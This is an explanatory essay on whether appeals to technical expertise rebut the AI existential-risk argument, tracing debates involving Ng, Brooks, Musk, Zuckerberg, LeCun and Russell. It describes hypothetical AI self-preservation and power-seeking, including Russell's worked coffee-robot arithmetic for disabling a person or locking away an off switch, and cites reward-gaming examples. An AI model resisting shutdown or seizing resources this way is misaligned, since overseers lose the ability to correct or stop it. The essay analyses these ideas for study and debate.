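# "You don't understand how language models work": technical standing as a reply to AI risk arguments

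## The risk argument and what counts as answering it

Since about 2015, people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have often been told that they do not understand the technology. Some critics object that the person giving the warning lacks credentials, having never built an AI system. Others briefly explain how the systems work, as though that settled the matter. People who believe in the risk make a similar appeal to authority when they cite the famous researchers who agree with them.

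In a typical example from March 2026, Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law site Patent Docs, called AI "a sophisticated autocomplete engine" and the AI apocalypse "almost certainly not coming". Borella argues that knowing what AI is helps explain why it will not take over the world, and describes a language model as a system trained to predict the next piece of text. That description is roughly right, but whether it answers the warning depends on what the warning was.

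### Four premises and a conclusion

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a leading version of the case in six premises. Shortened to four, the risk argument runs:

- P1. People may build AI systems more capable than themselves.
- P2. The goals of those systems may differ from what their makers intended.
- P3. Most goals would give such a system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
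- P4. Safeguards may not be ready in time, or may not hold.
- Conclusion. The chance of catastrophe is high enough to act on now.

"More capable" in P1 refers to the kind of system Carlsmith has in mind, one that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Such a system also makes and carries out plans, and it represents with reasonable accuracy how gaining power over people would affect those plans. A pocket calculator meets none of these conditions, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

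P2 rests on how developers train AI systems. They usually reward something measurable, rather than writing a goal in by hand, and hope the system learns what they meant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a paper critical of the risk argument, collects some of the standard examples of this going wrong. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys themselves, and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. The tomato designers chose a bad measure, whereas the measure for the chests was fine but the system learned the wrong goal from it.

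P3 is usually called instrumental convergence. Very different goals give a system the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. A machine sent to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch it if someone switches it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists three conditions for losing control of AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. P1 covers the capabilities, and P2 and P3 supply the propensity. P4 is the claim that people may fail to withhold the opportunity.

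Carlsmith puts a probability on each premise, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies. For the four-premise version that gives

P(catastrophe) = P(P1) × P(P2 | P1) × P(P3 | P1, P2) × P(P4 | P1, P2, P3)

where each factor is the probability that the thing in question actually happens. Carlsmith's own six numbers came to about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. To see how the multiplication behaves, take an invented 0.6 for every factor. The product is about 0.13. Now suppose a critic gives a convincing reason to lower just one of them to 0.1: the product drops to about 0.02. So a good reply to a single premise can do a great deal of damage. Merely observing that the argument has several steps does much less. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, to the effect that doomsday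 scenarios need a long run of if-thens and fail if any one of them fails. True, but the multiplication already allows for that, and the critic still has to say which factor is small and why.

The argument does not assume that AI is conscious or malicious, though people often read both assumptions into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the dangerous capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, with no assumption about whether the system experiences anything. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that an advanced AI probably would not "wake up" or be malicious. He worried that it would wipe people out as a side effect of using all available resources for its goals.

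The premises also don't contain a date. Muehlhauser reported that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly so that readers would picture living to see the answer, and says the main arguments do not depend on any particular period. The date does matter to the word "now" in the conclusion, because there would be no hurry if superhuman AI were a century off and safety research took ten years. Muehlhauser answered that the research and coordination would probably take several decades. A critic who relies on a distant date therefore also has to address how long preparation would take. Showing that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 refutes the forecast that it will, which some people do make, but does not refute the undated argument.

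### How a language model is made

Most of the recent replies are about language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might read "therapist" as "thera" and "pist" (Mind Matters, 2025).

In the first stage, pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network. At each position the network has to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the fragment "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", after which "grapes" and "apocalypse" should get very low probabilities. Suppose the real text continues with "expected". The model's error at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "expected". The loss over a text of N tokens is the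 average of these errors:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, two models might score on this one token as follows:

- p("expected") = 0.50, so the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69
- p("expected") = 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61

Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, so that the average falls. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts about professors. The result is a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

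Base models are odd to talk to. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small, old model. The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", as if from a history book. In ordinary text, a name does not usually follow those words.

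Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to requests. Developers train it further on example responses, then on human ratings of its responses and on problems with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Training on ratings and checked results is called reinforcement learning, and it aims to increase a reward instead of reducing prediction error, as pre-training does. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now lean towards whatever earned reward and no longer estimate what a web page would contain next. To make an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, developers then wrap the model in software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and keep notes.

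P2 becomes relevant when a model is trained with rewards, because the measured reward can differ from what the maker intended, as it did with the tomatoes. "Trained to predict the next token" accurately describes a base model but leaves out this reward stage. It is also a mistake, called the redescription fallacy, to conclude that a system lacks some ability because how it works can be described simply.

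### When to take an expert's word

Few people can check all of this for themselves, so it is reasonable to ask people who build the systems. How far to trust them is an old problem in the study of argument. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the appeal to expert opinion a simple form: a source is an expert in the field that contains some claim, the source asserts the claim, so the claim is true. Walton treats this as a sensible but defeasible argument, meaning that it stands for the time being and new information can knock it over. Six critical questions test it:

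- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What did the source actually assert?
- Is the source personally reliable?
- Do other experts say the same?
- Does the assertion rest on evidence?

There are also sub-questions, such as whether the source is biased. If someone asks one of these and gets no adequate answer, the appeal lapses. Walton insists on asking because of what he calls a halo effect, in which people give authorities too much credit and a layperson who doubts one looks presumptuous. He also discusses the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance and concludes that "an expert says so" is weak support or none. The questions are worth asking about AI even if one doesn't accept Mizrahi's conclusion.

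In this dispute, expert testimony is good evidence when the expertise covers the question, the experts broadly agree, they can give their reasons, and their interests are disclosed.

Many appeals to expertise go wrong because the expertise does not cover the claim in dispute. Someone who trains language models is well placed to say how training works and what the models can do at present. But P3 is about goals and plans in systems that may not exist yet, and P4 is largely about companies and governments. Muehlhauser made a similar point about predicting dates, arguing that expertise in building AI systems does not make AI scientists experts at long-term forecasting. The same limit applies to insiders who raise the alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not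 going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and said he could testify to what people inside those companies think, but that some of his other claims were outside his expertise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Anyone who says "the experts" have settled the overall question, in either direction, is counting only the experts on one side.

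People on both sides of the debate accuse others of being biased by their interests. Yampolskiy, who argues that the risk is real, compares AI developers who play it down to tobacco companies. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. The entrepreneur Messer (2026) claims in *The death of humanity* that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because that makes them important. Any of these suspicions may be correct about particular people. They are grounds for giving less weight to claims someone makes without support, but they don't weaken reasons that a stranger could check.

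Yampolskiy's paper also shows how hard it is to be consistent about expertise. It lists "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" among the biased objections, and answers that nobody has to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of biological weapons. That is a fair answer, but a few pages earlier the paper discounts critics who lack formal training in AI safety, such as web developers and psychologists. It also dismisses the majority view of AI researchers as irrelevant, on the grounds that facts are not up for a vote, yet defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus.

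### Three questions to put to a reply

A reply engages the risk argument if it denies one of the argument's premises and gives a reason that would weaken the argument if it were true.

You can answer an argument by showing that a premise is false, or by showing only that the case for the premise fails. Walton illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so you conclude that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

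Replies fall into three kinds. Some rest on standing alone, such as the complaint about non-coders. Like the lamp, this complaint can remove a reason for believing something, but only the reason that the speaker said it. Readers can assess P1 to P4 regardless of who wrote them. The complaint is fair when a warning rests only on testimony. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, observes that much of the coverage of Coxon assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. That coverage should have questioned their standing.

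Other replies combine an appeal to technical standing with a reason. The Argument's column quotes a 2025 article by Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic*, who complained that people "fail to grasp how large language models work" and that the models "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". Harper was disputing the claim that AI will transform the world. Suppose someone used the same words against the risk argument. Setting aside the charge of ignorance leaves the claim that models mimic rather than think and feel. A lack of feeling doesn't affect any premise. To challenge P1, the reply would also have to show that mimicry can never produce superhuman planning.

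The third kind is a reason that needs no technical standing, because readers can weigh it without knowing what its author has built. Thorstad's paper is a good example. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that an agent with those goals would not necessarily pursue power, still less pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophe would require an agent whose other concerns fail to hold it back, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not establish that such agents are likely.

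It can be attacked in the same way. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, and the model refused for the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people want, but weaker evidence about what they would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) responds to the related objection that moderate power might be enough for most purposes, arguing that massive power would still be better than moderate power for open-ended goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that critics like Thorstad find a lack of support for P3, or for a version strong enough for the argument to work, which is different from showing that it is false.

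Borella's essay makes stronger points than the phrase "autocomplete engine", which denies no premise unless someone adds why autocomplete must stay weak. The essay says that training data are running out and that larger models are bringing smaller gains, which would count against P1. It also says that even a 2% error rate is intolerable when a system makes tens of thousands of decisions in building a nuclear plant, and that courts, regulators and the public will push back, so people will keep control where it matters. Those points bear on P4. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) makes a weaker case. It calls it "ludicrous" to rank a model that predicts the next word with nuclear war, and adds that current methods cannot cause such events and future ones are unlikely to be more capable. The claim about current methods doesn't affect P1, which is about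 what people may build later, but the claim about future methods does deny it. Messer's employment statistics are irrelevant here because they count against forecasts of mass job losses, and no premise of the risk argument is about jobs.

A reply can fail all three questions and still have a true conclusion. Someone who offers only a list of degrees may be right that no catastrophe is coming, and a reply that passes may rest on a claim about data or scaling that turns out to be wrong. In Walton's scheme, a failed appeal to expert opinion leaves the claim it supported undecided rather than false.

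## Ng, Brooks and Musk: who is qualified to worry, 2015 to 2017

In February 2015 the website Fusion published an interview with Andrew Ng, still online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. The reporter begins by noting that Ng builds AI systems for a living, and contrasts him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The reporter writes that when such people talk about AI wiping out the human race, you can practically hear Ng's palm hitting his face.

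The reporter drew that contrast. Ng spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology", which relies a little on his experience, but he never called Musk or Hawking unqualified. He said he saw no realistic path from the software people were writing then to software that would "turn evil". Computers were becoming more intelligent, he said, but most of the people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to sentience. When the reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The reporter pointed out that this did not answer the question.

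Ng then said, in a comparison people still repeat, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying there of pollution, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He added that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said "I don't know how to productively work on that".

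### What the Mars comparison denies

Ng claimed that dangerous AI is very far off, that nobody can usefully work on it yet, and that there is no path to sentience. These claims affect the risk argument in very different ways.

Ng's long timescale is compatible with P1 if P1 has no date. He even seemed to accept something like P1 in the long run, since he told the same reporter that creativity would not always be beyond computers. But "hundreds of years" counts against the word "now" in the conclusion and against any dated version of the argument. Anyone who accepted Ng's timescale would have to give P1 a probability close to zero for Carlsmith's period.

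Ng also gave a reason that any reader could weigh. Translation software had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet it still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. This was decent evidence that training the translation systems of 2015 on more text would not produce human-level AI, but it was poor evidence about when somebody would find a better method, and in 2026 "hundreds of years" looks far too long.

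The claim about useful work is a separate objection, and probably the best one in the interview. If it is true, there is no point in acting now, however bad the danger. But it doesn't reduce the danger. If researchers can't start on safeguards until dangerous systems are close, they will have less time to finish, so P4 becomes more likely.

Members of *LessWrong*, a forum where many people worried about AI risk, discussed Ng's views at the time in a thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). One commenter had looked into the issue and still thought Ng's remark about productive work seemed accurate. Another listed the usual points of dispute, such as how soon the technology would arrive, and observed that none of them addressed Ng's objection that he could see no fruitful open problem to work on.

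No premise of the risk argument depends on AI becoming sentient. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, imagines that you analyse a program and find that it will carry out a plan to destroy humanity. You then learn that running it also produces a conscious mind. Your prediction stays the same, because you got it from the code. The argument doesn't require AI to be evil either, since the agent with a bucket over its head bore nobody any malice.

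### How the remark got shorter

Later versions kept the Mars comparison but dropped most of the rest. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes another wording from 2015, in which Ng still allows that there could be killer robots in the far future but doesn't mention productive work. Ng's own written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, instead has the punchline "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" It first appeared on the question site Quora.

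The Quora answer does give a technical reason. Almost all the value of AI at the time came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelled examples are scarce. Ng hoped for a breakthrough in methods that don't need labels, but wrote that "none of us can predict when there will be one". This is hard to reconcile with the interview, because if the timing can't be predicted, there is no basis for saying the breakthrough is centuries away.

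By March 2016 Ng had shortened the comparison to one sentence. Speaking in San Francisco the day after a Google program won at the board game Go, he said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". His position was much milder than the slogan suggests. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng had no objection to other people forming committees to study the matter, but didn't want to be on one.

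The oddest version appears in *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017), where Ng says of killer robots that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". In the Fusion interview he said that he couldn't usefully start on the problem, but here he is confident that people will be able to solve it. This version would deny P4, but he gives no reason for it.

### Russell on Mars

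Russell replied to the short version of Ng's remark, quoting only the words about worrying and overpopulation. In his notes, he traces them to a March 2015 article in *The Register*. He adds that Ng later replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri in the comparison.

Russell's main complaint is that the Mars analogy is false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. He also notes that Mars can support zero people, so even one astronaut would overpopulate it, which is why the groups planning to send people there are working on life support.

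Russell has a good answer to the objection that the risk is far away. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

Neither reply addresses Ng's complaint that he didn't know how to work productively on AI risk. People who want to deflect an asteroid know what they are trying to do to it, and people who design life support know that astronauts need oxygen. A researcher could accept that the AI problem is serious and its deadline uncertain, and still not know what to work on.

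Russell made a stronger case elsewhere. By May 2015, he had written on his website that the research questions were "beginning to be formulated" and ranged from provable properties of agents to broad philosophical problems. *Human Compatible* also describes a specific project, an AI that only answers questions and can output only conclusions that its information supports. Russell thinks people could check that restriction mathematically. He says the project leaves open how to control the process that chooses which calculations to run, since that process would have a reason to acquire more computing power. That is the sort of open problem Ng said he couldn't see, though Ng could still have replied that identifying a problem doesn't mean anyone can make progress on it yet.

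Other sceptics disagreed with Ng about this without seeming to notice. In July 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, answered Musk in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017). Walsh had surveyed 300 researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years, and he concluded that the problem needed no immediate attention. He added that a healthy research community was already working on it and would probably know what safeguards to use by the time they were needed. Walsh does engage with P4 and gives a reason, but his reason depends on people doing, in 2017, the work that Ng had said nobody could usefully do.

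### Brooks and the people who "don't work in AI"

Walsh was responding to a speech in which Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the biggest risk facing civilisation, and that governments should regulate it before it was too late. Two days after the speech, several robotics experts rejected this at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics, said that "we will always be in charge of our technology", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Brady's remark denies P4 without giving a reason.

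Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2016 he argued on the radio that Hawking and Musk were wrong, in WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016). In a July 2017 interview with the news site TechCrunch, partly reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that those who call AI an existential threat, including Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, have in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product.

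This was true of Hawking and Rees, but it removes only one reason to believe the warning, which is that they gave it. The point about products is more useful. Someone who has spent decades getting robots to work in people's homes knows how long the final stage of development takes, which is a reason to distrust short forecasts. That experience has no bearing on what a very capable system would do once it was built.

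Brooks then said that Musk and the others were mistakenly judging machines the way we judge people. When a person does something very well, we have a fair idea of what else that person can do, but the same inference fails for machines. After AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean and Chinese champions at Go, people concluded that it could do just about anything. It could not make breakfast or cross a road, as a human Go champion can. Brooks, who had recently visited DeepMind, also said that its staff admitted the matches could easily have gone very wrong.

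This reason doesn't depend on Brooks's credentials. Anyone can check that AlphaGo played Go and nothing else, and anyone who believed P1 because of AlphaGo should have become less confident in it. But it doesn't explain Musk's worry very well, because he was already saying in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", according to Fox Business' *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*, and AlphaGo did not beat the Korean champion until 2016. Nor does it show that P1 is false, since a warning against reading too much into one machine's performance leaves open what later machines will do.

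The interviewer objected that Musk was talking about how smart AI was going to be, not how smart it was. Brooks replied that a regulation either changes something today or applies to nothing. He asked what behaviour Musk wanted to change, and suggested starting with self-driving Teslas. His question is a fair one to put to someone demanding regulation, and it resembles Ng's question about what exactly anyone would do now. But it is an objection to Musk's remedy, and Brooks never went back to the question of what future systems might be like.

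### Did only outsiders worry?

Brooks named two people, but others made the same point about nearly everyone who was worried. The Irish Times (2017) quoted Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at the University of Washington, as saying that claims of an AI apocalypse come "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who have "no formal training in the field". Ford (2018) wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* that none of the prominent public figures who had weighed in were actual AI experts. ITIF (2018), a technology think tank, said that computer scientists who build and study AI "have a completely different view" from Musk.

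The blogger Scott Alexander had already checked this claim in May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He listed only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning, either full professors with highly cited papers or respected scientists in industry. Each had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term "singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. He found ten living researchers and added the late Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

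Russell was on the list, and so was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected the risks to become practically important once AI passed human level, some time in the mid-2020s. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought no one could really predict when human-level AI would arrive. Ng wrote something close to this on Quora, but McAllester drew the opposite conclusion, that it was prudent to start thinking about how to make AI friendly. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who had invented machine-learning methods, matters most here. His paper on the "basic drives" of advanced AI is an early statement of P3, a central premise of the supposed outsiders' argument.

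The Fusion article contained a counterexample too. A few paragraphs after contrasting Ng with Musk and Hawking, the reporter mentioned that Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

Alexander's list includes some people who weren't especially alarmed, because belief in a singularity was enough to qualify. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, looked forward to machines replacing us as our evolutionary heirs. A few worried insiders are still enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worried, but the list can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander went looking for people who had it. Measuring that takes a survey, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, carried out a much-quoted one in 2016.

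Alexander didn't think the two camps were very far apart. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and was often quoted in articles dismissing the risk, said when pressed that people should still think about it and design precautions, even if an uprising was very unlikely and very distant. Russell looked into a *Popular Science* article claiming that genuine AI researchers weren't worried, and found that all four researchers its author had spoken to had said the long-term safety of AI was important.

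In *Human Compatible* Russell calls this line of reply "We're the experts". He rightly objects that it attacks the messengers, but his defense of their credentials is less convincing. He writes that Musk and Gates had supervised and invested in AI projects, and that it would be absurd to call Turing or Marvin Minsky unqualified. But paying for research is different from doing it, and Turing never saw a modern learning system. Alexander's list, which Russell also cites, is the stronger answer. None of this addresses Ng's point about productive work, since the best-qualified people can worry about a problem and still have nothing useful to do about it.

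One of Alexander's commenters suggested that people who are optimistic about superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, so it's no surprise that some AI researchers believe in it. Alexander said he could accept that, as long as the same people didn't also dismiss outsiders for being ignorant, "because otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it would leave readers with only the arguments themselves to judge.

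Alexander also appealed to standing when it helped his case. In the same post, he complained that he saw little evidence that most AI researchers with opinions on AI risk understood the technical work on it. Five years later, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he called *Human Compatible* important partly because it showed that top scientists now thought the subject worth a book, though he admitted he was half-joking about how much Russell's eminence should count.

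### Musk and Zuckerberg

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told *Wired* in 2017 that "many of us have tried to educate" Musk about the real and imaginary dangers of AI, but "none of it has made a dent". Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, repeated the remark a week or so later as evidence that many experts agreed with Zuckerberg. The remark gives no reasons for thinking Musk is wrong. Domingos may have given Musk excellent ones in private, but a reader learns only that an expert disagrees with Musk and is tired of trying to persuade him.

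Musk did the same thing to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In a live broadcast in July 2017, Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being pretty irresponsible. He pointed to the good that AI would do, such as making cars safer and improving diagnosis. These benefits may well be real, but they don't contradict any of the four premises. Musk answered on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

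Musk's critics had been giving him this same reply, and it is no better coming from the worried side. Musk did not deny anything Zuckerberg had said, and he gave no reason. When a Twitter user asked him to write a blog post with some very strong arguments to win over the sceptics, Musk replied that a film was on the way, according to Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. That evening Zuckerberg published a post mentioning that a Facebook AI paper had just won an award, which Vanian took as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject perfectly well.

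Musk had an argument he could have used. In a Werner Herzog documentary, he had imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms manufacturers and starts a war. The story is far-fetched, but it illustrates P2 clearly, and you can understand or criticise it without knowing anything about Musk or Zuckerberg.

He came closer to giving a reason the following February, after the psychologist Steven Pinker had dismissed his warnings on a podcast. In a tweet quoted in Morris (2018), *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments*, Musk said humanity is in deep trouble if "even Pinker" can't tell narrow AI, such as the software in a car, from general AI with vastly more computing power and an open-ended goal. Musk was still being insulting, but he also drew a distinction that matters to P1 and P3. A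 car's software has one job and stops when the car is parked, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could do almost anything and its goal had no end point.

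## The 2019 dispute over whether machines would resist being switched off

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Tony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that an intelligent machine would have no wish to take over the world. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell and several other researchers debated it. Ben Pace later copied out the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The debate was about what a very capable machine would do, a question Musk's critics had mostly avoided. LeCun and Russell were both eminent in AI, so neither could win by pointing to his credentials.

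LeCun and Zador argued from biology that we tend to assume anything intelligent will want to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank. They thought intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do. They pointed to female Asian elephants, which are clever but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and to orangutans, which mostly live alone. They also argued that the survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems would have whatever goals we set for them. LeCun and Zador made the usual charge that fears of a takeover come from "a misunderstanding of AI", but they gave a reason for it.

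The risk argument doesn't rely on an evolved survival instinct, so the fact that AI systems did not evolve doesn't rebut it. Something else might make them protect themselves, as a commenter called Elliot Olds pointed out at the top of the thread. Olds wrote that people who worry about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal. In Olds's example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money.

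### Instrumental convergence

Olds was describing P3, or instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro published his paper on "basic drives" in 2008, and in 2012 Nick Bostrom gave what became the usual definition. He wrote that certain aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The standard examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's present goals. The last is the least obvious. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee expects to fetch less of it after being reprogrammed to fetch tea, so the change is a loss judged by its present goal.

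Bostrom's definition goes from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do, and that is the step Thorstad disputes.

### The coffee robot

Russell answered LeCun with a toy example in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for getting the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button.

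To put numbers on this, let delivering the coffee be worth 1, and let the chance that the person switches the robot off first be 0.1. The robot's two options are then worth:

- leave the person alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- disable the person: 1

The robot has no fear or hatred, and disables the person only because doing so gains it an expected tenth of a coffee. It would still press the button if the chance of being switched off were only 0.001, because leaving the person alone would then be worth 0.999 coffees rather than 1.

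Now add a penalty c to the robot's objective for disabling a person. Disabling is then worth 1 − c, and the robot does it only if 1 − c is more than 0.9, which means only if c is below 0.1. More generally, if the goal is worth V and the chance of shutdown is p, the robot disables the person only if

c < p × V

Russell proved that a machine can have a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. This refutes LeCun's often repeated claim, which Russell quoted in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that AIs will not have self-preservation instincts unless we build them in. Russell told LeCun that his own point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation". Nobody can dispute the arithmetic, but Russell did not prove that any real machine would have a c below the threshold, so it is reasonable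 to ask whether anyone would build such a robot.

The same arithmetic shows how large a safeguard in the objective would have to be for a given goal. A penalty of 5 is more than enough for one cup of coffee, but if the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of shutdown is still 0.1, the penalty must exceed 100. The value V of an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has no obvious upper limit.

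The penalty also has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 by disabling a person but only 0.01 by locking the off switch in a cupboard. Locking the cupboard is then worth 0.99, more than either alternative. The person is unhurt but can no longer turn the robot off.

The penalty also has to be part of the robot's own objective. Rodney Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the machine might understand them very well and still not count them as problems. For example, a robot can predict that you will be furious if it locks the cupboard, even when c, its penalty for doing so, is zero.

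### LeCun's five answers

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun gave five answers and complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. In the passage LeCun had in mind, Russell calls LeCun's claim "simply and mathematically false" and says that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms", but he does not use the word "stupid". LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to design superintelligent machines were "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they gave them. Neither man's intelligence has any bearing on the comparison of 1 with 0.9, but how careful future designers will be is a real question, and most of LeCun's answers depend on it.

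He first said that the robot's drive to preserve itself disappears once it has brought the coffee, and then you can turn it off. This denies P3 for tasks that end, and it is correct about the robot after the delivery, when being switched off can no longer stop it from finishing its task. But Russell's robot presses the button before the delivery, and Olds's stock-market AI never finishes, since it can always make more money. The answer works better as advice to designers, who could give powerful systems short tasks.

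LeCun next answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. This contradicts P2, because a machine whose objective contained the right safeguards would have the goals its makers intended. LeCun later compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough.

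Russell said that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his point, because Facebook had stopped after putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example helps both of them. Facebook's engineers were not stupid and still chose a bad objective, so a catastrophe would not require the idiots LeCun had in mind. But they also noticed the mistake and changed the objective.

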